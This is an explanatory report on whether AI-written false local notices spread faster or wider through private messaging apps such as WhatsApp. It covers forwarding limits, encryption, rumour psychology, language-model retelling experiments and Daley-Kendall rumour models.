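# How machine-generated falsehoods travel through private messaging networks

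## Private messaging, false local notices and the question asked

Private messaging apps let people send text, pictures, sound and video to chosen contacts and groups rather than to the public. The biggest is WhatsApp, owned by Meta. Gegenhuber, Frenzel and colleagues (2025), in *Hey there! You are using WhatsApp*, found about 3.5 billion accounts on it by checking generated phone numbers against the service. People use these apps for family talk, jokes and practical local news, such as a closed school, a burst water main or a shop that still has petrol. Some of that news is false. Since late 2022, anyone with a phone has also been able to ask a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to write it. The question is whether falsehoods written by AI travel through private chats faster, reach more people or are believed more than the ones people write unaided.

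### A boil-water notice

Northgate is an invented district of 20,000 people. On a Tuesday evening, some residents receive this message: "Northgate residents: bacteria found in water supply. Boil all tap water until Friday. Please tell elderly neighbours." The water is safe, and the water company has issued no warning.

To the people who first receive it, the message is a rumour, an unverified statement passed between people that may turn out to be true or false. If the company had confirmed the warning an hour later, it would still have been a rumour until then. Because the water is safe, the message is also a false local notice, meaning a false message presented as practical information for one place, such as a closure, danger, shortage or official order. Misinformation is false information of any kind, whatever the sender's motive. Disinformation is false information spread by someone who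 knows it is false. The Northgate notice is therefore disinformation when the prankster who wrote it sends it, but not when a neighbour passes it to her mother in good faith.

Knowing that a machine wrote a notice doesn't establish whether it is true or whether the sender meant to deceive. A worried resident might ask a chatbot to tidy up a warning half heard at a bus stop, then share the well-written but false result in good faith. A false notice also need not be made up. A genuine boil-water notice from last spring, or from another town's Northgate, becomes false when someone forwards it as a current local warning.

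### How the notice moves

The message starts as typed text in a chat between two people. The recipient forwards it to other chats, including a group for parents at a local school. A father there forwards it to the residents' group for his building, and someone in the building forwards it to a church group. Each copy arrives under the name of the person who forwarded it, with a small label showing that it came from elsewhere. The father sees that a mother he knows sent the message, but he sees nothing about the stranger who wrote it.

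The school, building and church groups are closed, meaning people can join only when a member adds or invites them. Anyone can join a public group through an openly posted link. Much of what researchers know comes from public groups because they can join them, but *Synopsis* (2025), which proposes a way to detect trends in encrypted messages, points out that most WhatsApp messages go to single contacts or small private groups. Closed groups can still be easy to fill. Digital Watch's *New WhatsApp features help manage unwanted groups* notes that the default privacy setting lets anyone add a user to a group until the user changes it.

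A cascade is the tree of forwards from one original message. Its depth is how many steps the message travels from its origin, and its breadth is the largest number of groups it reaches at any one step. The reproduction number, a term borrowed from the study of epidemics, is the average number of further groups to which one group passes the message. If that number is two, the first Northgate group leads to two more, then four, eight, sixteen and thirty-two, which makes 63 groups after five steps. At 200 members each, those groups have 12,600 memberships but fewer people, because neighbours tend to belong to the same groups. If the reproduction number stays below one, the cascade shrinks at each step and dies out.

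Some cascades are organised. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes how, in India's 2019 election, party workers at polling-booth level ran WhatsApp groups that relayed material from a state office down to villages, so one message could reach tens of millions of people within hours. Nobody has built such a network to spread claims about Northgate's tap water. A false local notice usually has to spread through groups that exist for other reasons.

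### The forwarding rules in late 2026

Until July 2018 a WhatsApp user could forward a message to as many as 256 people at once, and the copies carried no label. According to MIT Technology Review, the company began to restrict this after a series of mob lynchings in India that people linked to messages in WhatsApp groups. A January 2019 update to WhatsApp's *More changes to forwarding* (2018) set a worldwide cap of five chats, and in April 2020 WhatsApp limited the most travelled messages to one chat at a time. A further restriction on groups followed in 2022. Such a cap on how many chats a user can forward one message to at a time is a forwarding limit, and three of them now apply on WhatsApp:

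| State of the message | Label on the copy received | What one user can do in one go |
|---|---|---|
| Not yet forwarded | None | Forward to five chats, and all five may be groups |
| Already forwarded | "Forwarded", one arrow | Forward to five chats, of which only one may be a group |
| Passed through at least five forwards | "Forwarded many times", double arrow | Forward to one chat |

A message in the bottom row is a highly forwarded message, which the app identifies with a counter. *How forwarding works on WhatsApp*, from WABetaInfo, a website that tracks changes to the app, explains that each message contains a hidden number that goes up when someone forwards it but doesn't record the author or any earlier sender. Copies on different branches of a cascade can therefore have different counts. A copy forwarded six times may already show the double arrow, while another, two steps from the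 author, can still be forwarded under the looser rule.

Trials and measurements have to show whether forwarding limits work, but their design leaves two gaps. The cap applies to each act of forwarding, so a user can keep forwarding the same message to more chats. The counter is attached to the message, so text copied and pasted into a new message starts again from zero. Counts also go missing in practice. Melo, Hoseini and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Break the Chain*, studied about 10 million messages from 1,101 public groups in Brazil and found that 59% of duplicates of content that WhatsApp had flagged as forwarded many times did not carry the flag.

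Group size sets how many people a single forward can reach. WhatsApp doubled its cap from 512 members to 1,024 in 2022. On 19 November 2026, WABetaInfo's *WhatsApp is rolling out larger group chats with 1500 members* reported a rise to 1,500, which existing groups receive automatically. The change is reaching accounts gradually. Two days later, Lacsina's *WhatsApp raises group chat limit to 1,500 members* found that the company's Help Centre still listed 1,024. The announcement group of a WhatsApp "community", which brings several groups together, can hold 2,000. Members can now also share a group's message history with newcomers, so a resident who joins on Wednesday may see a notice posted on Tuesday.

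Telegram groups can have up to 200,000 members, and the app's ordinary chats do not use end-to-end encryption; users must open a "secret chat" with one other person to get it. Signal encrypts every chat end to end, caps groups at 1,000 members and, as ProPublica's *How Facebook undermines privacy protections for its 2 billion WhatsApp users* reported, deliberately gathers far less data about its users than WhatsApp does. *One Protocol to Rule Them All?* (2023), a study of what would happen if rival apps had to exchange messages, concludes that forwarding limits would work across apps only if every company kept compatible records of forwards.

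### What the platform can see

End-to-end encryption lets only the sender and recipients of a message read it. The sender's phone scrambles the Northgate notice before sending it, the platform's servers pass on the scrambled version, and only the phones of the people in the chat hold the keys to unscramble it. WhatsApp's *Privacy Policy* states without qualification that "not even WhatsApp" can read personal messages. WhatsApp therefore cannot use the usual tools of a public platform, such as searching its servers for "boil all tap water", attaching a correction, or running a detector to estimate whether a machine wrote the text.

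WhatsApp can still see a good deal. It keeps a register of accounts by phone number, and it must know how many members a group has because it caps group membership. The University of Kent's *On WhatsApps Privacy Policy* lists the time, frequency and duration of use among the data the company collects, along with who exchanges messages and calls with whom. An operator could use these patterns to map its users' contacts, as Gegenhuber and colleagues observe. The company also measures forwarding in some way, since it announced that total forwards had fallen by 25% after an earlier limit. That figure measures the volume of forwarding but not the content. The app on the phone can label a single message without anyone at the company reading it, because the forwarding counter travels with the message.

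The platform receives message content when a user reports it. According to WhatsApp's *How to block and report someone*, reporting a sender or group gives the company the last five messages the user received from them, along with the sender's or group's identity and the time and type of message. A technique called message franking puts a cryptographic stamp on each message so that nobody can fake a report. Reports come only after the notice has arrived, and they depend on the reader being suspicious, but *One Protocol to Rule Them All?* still ranks them as the most effective form of moderation at scale in encrypted systems. *Outside Looking In* (2022) adds that people may not report a message if doing so would expose their own private details.

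Outsiders also depend on volunteers. A tipline is a number or account to which people send suspicious messages for fact-checking. *How can we combat online misinformation?* (2022) describes tiplines on WhatsApp and on LINE, an app popular in Japan and Taiwan. In data donation, users agree to give researchers messages from their own groups. *Structural Dynamics of Harmful Content Dissemination on WhatsApp* (2025) draws on one of the largest such collections, from 3,500 users and 5,953 groups in Uttar Pradesh, in northern India. Even with a collection that size, researchers see only the groups that donors belong to and can't follow a notice once somebody forwards it outside them.

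### What AI could change

"Spreads more" can refer to a message's speed, its reach (how many people receive it) or its credibility (how far they believe it). These can vary independently. Suppose the Northgate notice eventually reaches 10,000 phones. If that takes two hours, most residents have read it before the water company notices the problem. If it takes three days, Friday has come and the notice is out of date. Similarly, in the simulations in *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?* (2019), caps of about five forwards delayed a message by up to two orders of magnitude compared with the old limit of 256, but very contagious content could still reach the whole network.

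Credibility is also a separate matter, because people forward warnings they only half believe. Boiling a kettle takes little effort, and a resident may think it safer to pass the warning on. The useful skill is discernment, the ability to tell true notices from false ones. Lower belief is not always an improvement, because someone who doubts every notice will ignore the real ones as well as the false ones.

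AI could act on speed, reach and credibility by three routes, and evidence for one is poor evidence for the others.

A language model could most obviously make a false notice more convincing by improving its wording. It can add a reference number and a helpline, keep a calm official tone and avoid spelling mistakes. That should raise the notice's fluency, or how easily it reads, which can affect whether readers believe it. The gain may be small for boil-water notices, though, because real ones are short and public, and a hoaxer has always been able to copy one and change the name of the district. When the notice comes from a friend, readers may also give more weight to who sent it than to how it is written.

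One person with a model can extend a notice's reach by producing fifty versions in a few minutes, because each version is a new message with its forwarding count at zero. A resident who gets the warning twice, in different words and from different groups, may take the second as confirmation of the first. But writing the text was seldom the hard part. The author still has to get the notice into closed groups where people know one another, and a model's writing skill does not provide access to them. An outsider can instead build new groups by adding strangers. Gegenhuber and colleagues showed that strangers were once easy to find by testing more than 100 million phone numbers an hour without being effectively blocked, a weakness that has since been fixed.

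The last route is adapting hoaxes to local languages and places. A hoaxer with a list of 400 districts could use a language model to write a separate notice for each, in the right language and naming the right water company and real streets. Before language models, this took local knowledge or a lot of time. Local details make a notice convincing in its own district but give people elsewhere little reason to pass it on, so any increase in reach would come from many small cascades and would be hard to detect from outside.

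Experiments that show readers one machine-written text beside one human-written text test only the effect of wording. To test volume or local adaptation, researchers would have to follow many messages through real groups and know which ones a machine wrote, and AI-written text is hard to count even in public posts.

Most of the research is also about subjects other than local notices. *WhatsApp Tiplines and Multilingual Claims in the 2021 Indian Assembly Elections* (2025) reviews earlier work on encrypted apps, most of it from elections in India and Brazil. The best-known figure from that work is a 2020 estimate by Garimella and Eckles that up to 13% of images in large public groups during a general election were false or misleading. Those images are quite different from a text about tap water in a group of school parents. Melo and colleagues studied groups that existed for political discussion.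 The pandemic then led to many studies of cures and vaccines.

A false local notice differs from a false political claim in ways that could help or hinder its spread. Party loyalty gives nobody a reason to believe it, one call to the water company can show whether it is true, and it expires within days. But the precaution it recommends is easy and sensible, and it concerns the reader's own home. Applying a study of election messages to boil-water notices is therefore an inference. The inference is safer where the finding depends on a general mechanism, such as trust in the person who forwarded the message, and weaker where it depends on politics.

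## Rumour psychology and experiments that pass a message along a chain

Most research on why people pass on rumours is older than the mobile phone. Psychologists and sociologists studied rumours among soldiers, on housing estates and after floods and earthquakes. Some treated a rumour as a report that starts out accurate and that people distort as they repeat it. Others treated it as an explanation that a group puts together when nobody in authority has supplied one. Tamotsu Shibutani's encyclopedia entry *Rumor* describes both views and favours the second.

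An AI tool that copies and polishes text should change rumours a great deal if they are damaged reports. If they are instead explanations that suit a group, their wording should matter less than whether the group already had an explanation.

### Why people pass rumours on

Gordon Allport and Leo Postman, two American psychologists, worried that wartime rumours were harming morale. In *The Psychology of Rumor* (1947) they offered a formula for how much rumour to expect:

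R ∼ i × a

In the formula R ~ i × a, R is the amount of rumour in circulation, i is how important the subject is to the people concerned, and a is how ambiguous the evidence about it is. Because i and a are multiplied, a rumour needs both importance and ambiguity. If they were added, murky facts could produce plenty of rumours about a subject nobody cared about.

In Northgate, everyone drinks the water, so importance is always high. Ambiguity is high if the taps ran brown on Monday and the company hasn't explained why, and low if the company's website describes the supply as normal and people trust the website. Trust matters because Allport and Postman thought ambiguity could arise from distrust of the news as well as from a lack of news, according to *World War II rumor clinics helped America battle wild gossip*, an article on wartime efforts to fight rumours.

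The formula is less exact than it looks. Allport and Postman adapted it from earlier work on how people make predictions, not from data on rumours, and neither importance nor ambiguity has a unit. It can rank two situations when one is both more important and more ambiguous, but it can't settle whether a vital subject with fairly clear facts will produce more rumours than a minor subject with very unclear ones. Shibutani notes that nobody had demonstrated the exact relationship, although he thinks the formula names the right variables. Most rumours of that period also differed from a false boil-water notice, which expresses fear. Of 1,000 that researchers collected in the summer of 1942, 65.9% set one group of people against another and only 25.4% expressed fear.

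Some field evidence suggests that importance affects how a rumour spreads. In 1948 Leon Festinger and his colleagues studied a rumour among residents of a housing project that a community worker setting up a nursery school was a communist. Of the residents with children aged one to five, 62% had heard it, compared with 28% of the others. Parents of small children had more reason to care about a nursery, but they probably also knew one another better, so we can't tell from the figures how much of the difference came from interest and how much from contact. The same problem would arise in a Northgate parents' group, where people have the same worry and are in the same chat.

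Ralph Rosnow, a psychologist who revised the theory in work published in 1991 and 2001, objected that it left out emotion. He added anxiety, which is easy to confuse with uncertainty. A resident is uncertain if she doesn't know whether the water is safe, and anxious if she dreads what will happen to her baby if it isn't. Rosnow also replaced importance, which researchers had found hard to measure, with involvement, meaning how much the outcome affects the person. Finally, he added belief. He concluded that people tend to pass on rumours they find credible, but pay less attention to whether a rumour makes sense when they are intensely anxious.

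Whether people believe a rumour can depend on their existing attitudes and circumstances. In 1945, Floyd Allport and Milton Lepkin studied belief in wartime stories about waste and special privilege. People accepted the stories more readily if they thought rationing unfair, if shortages had inconvenienced them, or if they had no close friends or relatives in combat zones. They were already resentful, which made them more receptive. A resident who already thinks the water company incompetent may likewise need little persuading to believe a false notice about it, whether it is well or badly written.

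Shibutani argued that people start rumours when they want more news than official channels supply. They pool what they know, guess at the rest and settle on the version that seems most plausible. How carefully they do this depends on how excited they are. When excitement is mild, rumours travel through existing networks, people judge them critically, and the version they settle on is reasonably accurate. In a catastrophe, people talk to anyone, become less critical, and act on reports they would otherwise question. When they are bored, they pass on stories for fun without believing them.

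The closest older parallel to a false local notice is a 1955 rumour that fits the excited pattern. One week after severe floods, people fled Port Jervis, New York, on a rumour that a dam was about to break. Most residents turned first to friends and relatives, but some shouted the warning to anyone within range.

The social psychologists Nicholas DiFonzo and Prashant Bordia tested the group explanation by watching people discuss a rumour in online chat groups over six days. They found regular patterns in what people wrote and how much each person took part, as one would expect if the group were working on a problem together. These chat groups are much more like a residents' group on WhatsApp than a laboratory is, but their members were discussing the rumour, and people forward many messages without discussing them.

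The sociologist H. Taylor Buckner proposed in 1965 that whether a rumour becomes more or less accurate depends on the frame of mind in which people receive it. People who know something about the subject, or are suspicious of the source, tend to weed out errors. People who can't or don't want to judge the rumour tend to add errors. In a third frame of mind, simple transmission, the content means little to people and they just pass it on. Buckner thought that repeated contact within a group strengthens whichever tendency is already there, so a rumour becomes more accurate as it circulates in a critical group and less accurate in an uncritical one.

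### Rumours after the Bihar earthquake of 1934

On Monday 15 January 1934 an earthquake struck northern Bihar, in eastern India. *The North Bihar earthquake of the 15th January, 1934* (1934), a report in the journal *Current Science*, shows how slowly news of the damage reached Calcutta. People there felt the shock for more than three minutes. News of severe damage in Patna, Monghyr and Jamalpur arrived the next morning, but news from the worst-hit districts took two or three days.

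Jamuna Prasad, an Indian psychologist, collected the rumours that spread after the earthquake. *Experiencing the Extraordinary and the Ordinary*, a historical account, describes how he used interviews, his own observations and newspaper reports in what appears to have been the first academic research on the earthquake. In his 1935 article he argued that an unexplained change leaves people with a distracting sense that something is missing, and that they try to fill the gap.

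Many of the rumours Prasad collected predicted worse disasters, yet came from places where people had felt the shock but suffered no damage. Festinger later asked why frightened people would spread something more frightening. His answer was that the rumours gave them a reason for a fear they already had. This puzzle helped lead him to the theory of cognitive dissonance, the idea that people find inconsistency uncomfortable and try to reduce it. By the same reasoning, Northgate residents who have felt uneasy since the taps ran brown might welcome a notice about bacteria because it explains their unease.

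People in Bihar were still easily frightened two years later. *Earthquake Predicted*, a newspaper report of February 1936 in the archive Papers Past, describes people in Bihar, Assam and north-eastern Bengal sleeping in the open despite intense cold in the hills, after priests and astrologers forecast a great earthquake within a fortnight. Three weeks of real tremors had made the forecast easier to believe, but sleeping outdoors in winter is still a much harder precaution than boiling a kettle.

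Prasad recorded rumours that were already circulating. He had no list of the ones that died out and no comparable town where reliable news arrived the same day. His study fits the idea that rumours grow where news is missing, but it can't measure how much the lack of news contributed to that growth.

### What retelling does to a message

Psychologists have run transmission chain experiments since William Stern did so in 1902. Each participant retells a message to the next, so that the researcher can track how it changes. In Allport and Postman's version, the first participant looked at a picture and described it to a second, who had not seen it and then described it to a third. About 70% of the details disappeared within the first five or six retellings.

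Allport and Postman named three changes. Levelling is the loss of detail, which leaves a shorter account that is easier to grasp. Sharpening is the increased prominence of the few details that remain. Assimilation is the drift of the story towards what the tellers already expect. The best-known case of assimilation involves a picture of a white man holding a razor. According to Macmillan's textbook caption *Spreading Rumors*, people eventually remembered the man with the razor as Black.

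Others repeated these experiments and got much the same results, but researchers disagree about whether the method resembles rumour at all. Participants in a chain hear the message once, from one person, can't ask questions, and must pass it on whether or not they care about it or believe it. In ordinary life people ask who said so, hear several versions and keep quiet about the ones they doubt. DeFleur (1962), in *Mass Communication and The Study of Rumor*, associated levelling, sharpening and assimilation particularly with laboratory work.

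Field studies gave the critics some support. Theodore Caplow, who studied American soldiers in the South Pacific during the Second World War, found that many reports became more accurate as they spread. Men in danger tried to check what they heard. They dropped details that officers denied and stopped exchanging rumours with people who had proved unreliable. In 1955 Stanley Schachter and Harvey Burdick arranged for a school principal to remove four girls from class without explanation, and planted a rumour that this had to do with missing examination papers. The rumour spread without distortion.

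Warren Peterson and Noel Gist found a different pattern when they studied the rumours that followed the murder of a 15-year-old girl. Suspicion settled on a man who had employed her as a babysitter, and people kept adding new details about his marriage and his movements that night. Shibutani suggests that researchers disagree partly because they count different things. Each item may get shorter while the number of items grows.

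These rumours were all spoken, and the ones that stayed accurate were short or mattered to the people telling them. The Northgate notice is 17 words long and concerns the reader's own kitchen, so even by word of mouth it would probably have lost less detail than descriptions of pictures do in laboratory experiments.

### What better wording should do

None of these theorists wrote about fluent machine text, but the table gives an inference about it from each account, along with a finding that would count against that inference.

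| Account | Expected effect of better wording on a false notice | A finding that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Allport and Postman | Small, because wording changes neither how much the water matters nor what else residents know | In the same place on the same day, a polished notice spreads much further than a clumsy one |
| Shibutani | Larger when the text fits what the group already takes for granted, so local detail should beat general polish | Standard official prose does as well as text written for the group |
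| Rosnow | More belief, and so more sharing, among mildly worried people; little extra sharing among frightened ones | Polish raises sharing equally among calm and frightened readers |
| Buckner | Strong in groups that can't or won't check, and weak where a member knows the subject | Well-informed groups accept polished notices as often as other groups |

Allport and Postman's formula suits an open question that people keep talking about, but it fits poorly when a false message appears to settle the question. For example, a notice with a reference number and a Friday deadline looks like an answer to whether the water is safe. If readers accept it, ambiguity falls, and the formula implies less rumour. Yet readers who think the matter is settled are the most likely to forward the notice as plain news.

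Rosnow's account also suggests that readers' mood could change an experiment's results. If fear makes people less careful about plausibility, an experiment in which calm volunteers rate a notice could find a real effect of wording that would shrink when people were frightened.

### Exact copies and rewritten ones

Forwarding makes an exact copy, so levelling no longer happens by itself. Under the old laboratory conditions, little of a hoaxer's careful phrasing would have survived past the sixth listener. A message forwarded on an app still has its reference number, helpline and street names when it reaches the sixth phone, so wording can matter more than it did by word of mouth. This is a reason to expect AI-written text to have a greater effect than the older theories would allow.

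Copying also removes a means of correction. Caplow's soldiers could drop a false detail and pass on the rest, but someone who taps "forward" sends the whole notice without the discussion around it. Suppose a mother in the Northgate school group replies that her sister works for the water company and the notice is false. If a father then forwards the notice to his building's group, her reply doesn't go with it, and that group has to work out the truth from scratch. Shibutani's process, in which people challenge the details that don't fit until a plausible account remains, can still take place in each group, but it doesn't change the forwarded text.

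People can still shape what circulates by choosing what to forward. If a hoaxer uses a model to put out fifty versions of a notice, residents may unintentionally favour the ones that best fit their own area, and those versions would spread furthest. Something like assimilation would then return, with the model producing the variations and people selecting among them. Testing this would require the text of all fifty versions and a record of where each one went.

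The wording of a notice changes only when somebody rewrites it, for instance by summarising it, translating it, typing out a voice message or asking a chatbot to tidy it up. Language models make such rewriting easy, and several teams have tested what happens when models do it repeatedly.

### Chains of language models

These experiments replace the people in the laboratory chain with copies of a model. The first copy receives a text and an instruction and writes a new text. The next copy, which has no memory of the first step, receives only that new text and the same instruction, and so on down the chain.

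Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, gave Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash an invented 195-word news story about a city renovating its libraries and told it to share the important parts with the next AI agent. They ran the chain 100 times, for 100 steps each, and tracked 26 pieces of information. On average, 8.8 survived. Most of the loss came in the first 20 steps, and the story ended at about 50 words. The city's name survived in every run. Hedges, the phrases that marked something as uncertain, were among the first things lost, and half had disappeared after one step. However, the story contained only one place name and two hedges, so this contrast rests on very few items.

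Other experiments suggest that this shortening, though it resembles levelling, came from the instruction or the model. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Prosocial Irrationality for LLM Agents*, passed ten stories along chains of 15 agents, with instructions designed to make each agent paraphrase the story. The stories grew longer with both GPT-3.5 and the more capable GPT-4. People shorten stories because they forget, but a model that has the text in its input doesn't have to remember it.

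The better model, GPT-4, also changed the meaning far less. Human judges decided that 45.5% of GPT-3.5's retellings no longer carried the same information, against 9.5% for GPT-4. Software that scores similarity of meaning gave figures of 75.8% and zero. The size of the gap depends on the measure, but GPT-4 did better on both. Models have improved a great deal since, so accidental garbling probably accounts for a shrinking share of the changes machine rewriting makes to a notice.

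The remaining effect is a pull towards certain kinds of text. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, measured this pull with six models, 20 starting texts and three instructions: rephrase the text, take inspiration from it, or continue it. They ran five chains of 50 steps for each combination, 1,800 in total, and scored the text at each step for toxicity (rude or disrespectful language), positivity, reading difficulty and length.

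They then asked whether different starting texts ended up in the same place. For each property, they fitted a straight line that predicts the final value from the initial one:

final = I + s × initial

Differences between the starting texts persist in full if s is 1, while every chain ends at the same value if s is 0. When s lies between −1 and 1, starting each new chain from the end of the last one brings the text ever closer to a fixed value, I / (1 − s), called an attractor. Its strength is 1 − |s|. For example, using invented numbers for length, if I is 240 characters and s is 0.2, the attractor is 240 / 0.8, or 300 characters, and its strength is 0.8. A text of 100 characters grows to 260 after the first chain and 292 after the second, while a text of 1,000 characters shrinks to 440 and then 328.

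Perez and colleagues found an attractor in every combination of model, instruction and property. The pull was strongest for toxicity, which settled close to zero. On average, GPT-3.5 made texts shorter and GPT-4o mini made them longer. Looser instructions pulled harder, with "continue" having the strongest effect, followed by "take inspiration" and then "rephrase". Asking a model to reword a notice should therefore produce something close to the original, while repeatedly asking for another notice along the same lines will move the text towards the model's usual style. If so, a hoaxer's fifty versions could end up sounding alike.

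### Certainty, credibility and fear

A false warning often starts as a doubtful one, as when a resident who half hears something at a bus stop types that the water might be unsafe. To see how machine rewriting affects such doubt, Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote ten short texts about artificial sweeteners and body weight. The texts had the same factual content but ranged from extremely hedged to absurdly certain. On an assertiveness scale from 0 to 10, they initially scored between 2.4 and 7.2. After 100 rewriting steps, all of them scored around 4.4.

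The movement went both ways, so the half-heard warning would come out firmer, while the Northgate notice, already a flat statement and two orders, would tend to come out softer. A chatbot's default habits could therefore help an honest mistake more than a deliberate hoax, at least if the hoaxer doesn't specify a tone.

Ghafouri and Ferrara also recruited online participants, around 200 for each part of the study, and gave some the original sweetener texts and others the versions from the end of the chain. Participants rated them from 1 to 7. For the hedged text, average credibility rose from 3.78 to 4.42 after rewriting, and willingness to share it rose from 3.19 to 4.20. Willingness to use sweeteners fell from 2.93 to 2.53, but the drop was too uncertain to count as a finding.

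The loss of hedges can't fully explain the gain in credibility, because the text that began as overconfident gained more than the hedged one (0.90 points against 0.64), even though rewriting made it less certain. A simpler explanation is that both originals were oddly written. The most hedged version describes its own claim as "a tentative observation subject to interpretation", and the most extreme dismisses doubters as deluded. Nearly any rewriting would improve them. The experiment included no versions rewritten by people, so it can't show whether a careful person would have done as well as the machine. Participants also didn't rate texts after one or two machine rewrites, which are more likely in a private chat than a hundred.

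Readers also learned less from the polished text. In the test with the library story, participants who read the original answered 81% of factual questions correctly, compared with 42% for those who read the final version. They also rated the shorter version as less informative. A boil-water notice contains few facts, but one of them is usually the date. Dates survived in only about a third of cases, and a warning without its date can circulate again months later.

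Under Rosnow's theory, the results on emotion are the most relevant to sharing. Ghafouri and Ferrara had models pass along posts about leaving a job and moving to a new city, each written to express one emotion. While the models wrote for one another, 96% of the anxious posts were still mainly anxious after 100 steps. After a final instruction to share the text with a human reader, only 27% were, and more than half had become hopeful. If anxiety makes people pass on a warning, a chatbot that reassures by default would make the warning less likely to spread.

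Participants also found the rewritten emotional posts less genuine. Ratings for a mildly emotional post fell from 5.25 to 3.72. In a chat between friends, this could make a notice less convincing, at least when the sender presents it as her own words.

Other work suggests that a rewritten warning could still mention the bacteria after losing its tone of panic. According to Perez and colleagues' summary, Alberto Acerbi and Joseph Stubbersfield found in 2023 that models in a chain tend to keep much the same kinds of information as people do, including information about threats. However, posts about a new job are very different from a public warning, and a model may well handle a safety message differently.

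### How much the instructions decide

Nearly all of these results come from experiments that used one or a few fixed instructions, so the instructions themselves may have produced the behaviour. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), an audit of experiments that use groups of language models to imitate human societies, repeats the rumour chain of Liu and colleagues, whose agents were told to pass the message on "as accurately as possible". Without those words, the meaning drifted from the original significantly faster, so the instruction explains at least part of the high accuracy in the first experiment.

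In a third version, the instruction was to be as inaccurate as possible. The audit found no statistically significant difference between this version and the one with no accuracy instruction. The p-value was 0.079, close to the usual cut-off of 0.05, so the two conditions may be the same or the experiment may have been too small to tell them apart.

The instructions had a larger effect in a fake news simulation that *The PIMMUR Principles* also repeated. In the original, two agents began with a false story, and agents then met at random and decided whether to believe it. All were told that people show confirmation bias, a preference for information that matches what they already think, and that they should do the same. On average, 56% of agents ended up believing the story, compared with 33% without that instruction. Results varied widely between runs, but the gap also appeared when the auditors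 reworded the prompts. The 56% figure therefore partly reflects the experimenters' instructions and is not a reliable measure of how false stories spread.

The audit covered 576 such simulations in 350 papers, and 91.1% broke at least one of its six rules for a valid experiment. Six recent models, shown only the instructions, correctly guessed what the experimenters were studying in 65.2% of cases. A model that recognises a famous experiment may reproduce the textbook result. The same six models judged that about half of the instructions steered the agents too much. That estimate is rougher, because the models agreed only moderately with human judges and tended to flag harmless instructions, such as giving an agent a personality.

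The criticism also applies to the newer work. Ghafouri and Ferrara told each model to pass on the important parts, which is close to asking for a summary, so the instruction caused part of the loss of detail in their chains. The criticism applies less to the results of Perez and colleagues, who deliberately varied their instructions and found similar trends when they reworded them.

Outside experiments, the content of a machine-generated false notice also depends on the instructions given to the chatbot. A worried resident might ask it to make a half-heard warning clearer, while a hoaxer might ask for the same warning in the style of the water company, urgent and with no hint of doubt. The two could get very different notices from the same sentence. An experiment that repeats one neutral instruction along the chain tests neither request.

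## Mathematical models of how a rumour spreads

In Ghafouri and Ferrara's experiment, machine rewriting made readers more willing to share a text. The number of extra people the text would reach also depends on how often people would have shared it anyway and on what makes them stop. Since the 1960s, mathematicians have studied this with models that track how many people know a rumour, whatever it says.

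### The Daley–Kendall model

In 1964 William Goffman and Vaun Newill compared the spread of information to that of an infectious disease. Daley and Kendall (1964) replied in *Epidemics and Rumours* that the mathematics of epidemics can be applied to rumours, but the results may differ depending on what makes a rumour die out. People recover from flu whether or not their neighbours have it, but Daley and Kendall assumed that people stop telling a rumour when they find that others already know it.

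The Daley–Kendall model divides a population into ignorants, who have not heard the rumour; spreaders, who are telling it; and stiflers, who know it but have stopped telling it. People meet in pairs at random. If a spreader meets an ignorant, the ignorant becomes a spreader. If a spreader meets a stifler, the spreader stops, and if two spreaders meet, both stop.

Let x, y and z be the shares of ignorants, spreaders and stiflers. In a large population, with a suitable unit of time, they change as follows:

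dx/dt = −xy

dy/dt = xy − y(y + z)

dz/dt = y(y + z)

The term xy is the rate at which spreaders meet people who haven't heard, and y(y + z) is the rate at which they meet people who have. The three shares add up to 1, so the second equation simplifies to dy/dt = y(2x − 1). The number of spreaders therefore grows while more than half the population hasn't heard the rumour, and shrinks after that.

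Belen and Pearce (2004), in *Rumours with General Initial Conditions*, solve the equations by dividing the second by the first, which removes time. If the rumour starts with very few spreaders, the result is:

y = 2(1 − x) + ln x

Here ln is the natural logarithm. When half the population has heard the rumour, x is 0.5 and y is 1 − ln 2, or about 31%, the largest share ever spreading it at once. Lebensztayn and Rodriguez (2025), in *The maximum proportion of spreaders in stochastic rumor models*, proved that the peak in the random version of the model also approaches this value as the population grows. The rumour ends when y falls back to zero, at an x of about 0.203. If Northgate's 20,000 residents mixed at random, about 6,100 would be spreading the notice at its peak, and about 4,060 would never hear it.

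### Why a fifth of people never hear

The 20% figure is easiest to explain with a variant that Daniel Maki and Maynard Thompson published in 1973. In their version, when two spreaders talk, only the one who started the conversation stops spreading the rumour.

Everyone who hears the rumour then accounts for two conversations, the one in which they heard it and the one that made them stop spreading it. If a share x never hears it, spreaders start 2(1 − x) conversations for each person in the population. They choose whom to talk to at random, so the chance that nobody tells a given person is e^(−2(1 − x)). That chance must equal x, which again gives x = 0.203. The rumour dies while a fifth of people are still unaware of it because each spreader stops after one conversation with someone who already knows it.

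The Daley–Kendall and Maki–Thompson models share the same equations in a large population. When two spreaders meet in the Daley–Kendall model, both stop spreading the rumour instead of just one, but these meetings happen half as often. Some papers give the Maki–Thompson figure as 0.238, which Belen and Pearce attribute to a misprint.

Duan (2020), in *The Proportion of the Population Never Hearing a Rumour*, found that the share of people who never hear a rumour falls exponentially with the number of failed attempts people make to pass it on before losing interest. By the counting argument above, this share would be about 6% if people stopped after two failures and 2% if they stopped after three.

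Starting with more spreaders makes little difference. If 10% of the population is spreading the rumour at the start, Belen and Pearce's formula predicts that 20.1% of the population never hears it, compared with 20.3% when very few people start it. Even when nearly everyone is a spreader at the start, about 37% of the few who don't yet know the rumour never hear it, because spreaders mostly meet one another and stop.

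Better wording has a modest effect too. Ducasse (2026), in *Propagation of opinions on a network*, uses one rate, α, for how readily a listener takes up the rumour and another, β, for how readily a spreader gives up. The final share who haven't heard depends only on their ratio:

x = e^(−(1 + α/β)(1 − x))

When the two rates are equal, 20.3% of people never hear the notice. If better wording raised α by 10%, that share would fall to 17.8%, and about 500 more people in Northgate would hear it.

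The effect is small partly because no rumour fails in this model. At the start nobody else knows the rumour, so the first spreader cannot meet anyone who would make them stop. Ducasse calls this a hair-trigger effect, meaning that a rumour starting with a tiny number of people always reaches some fixed share of the population. An epidemic, by contrast, dies out if each patient infects fewer than one other person on average.

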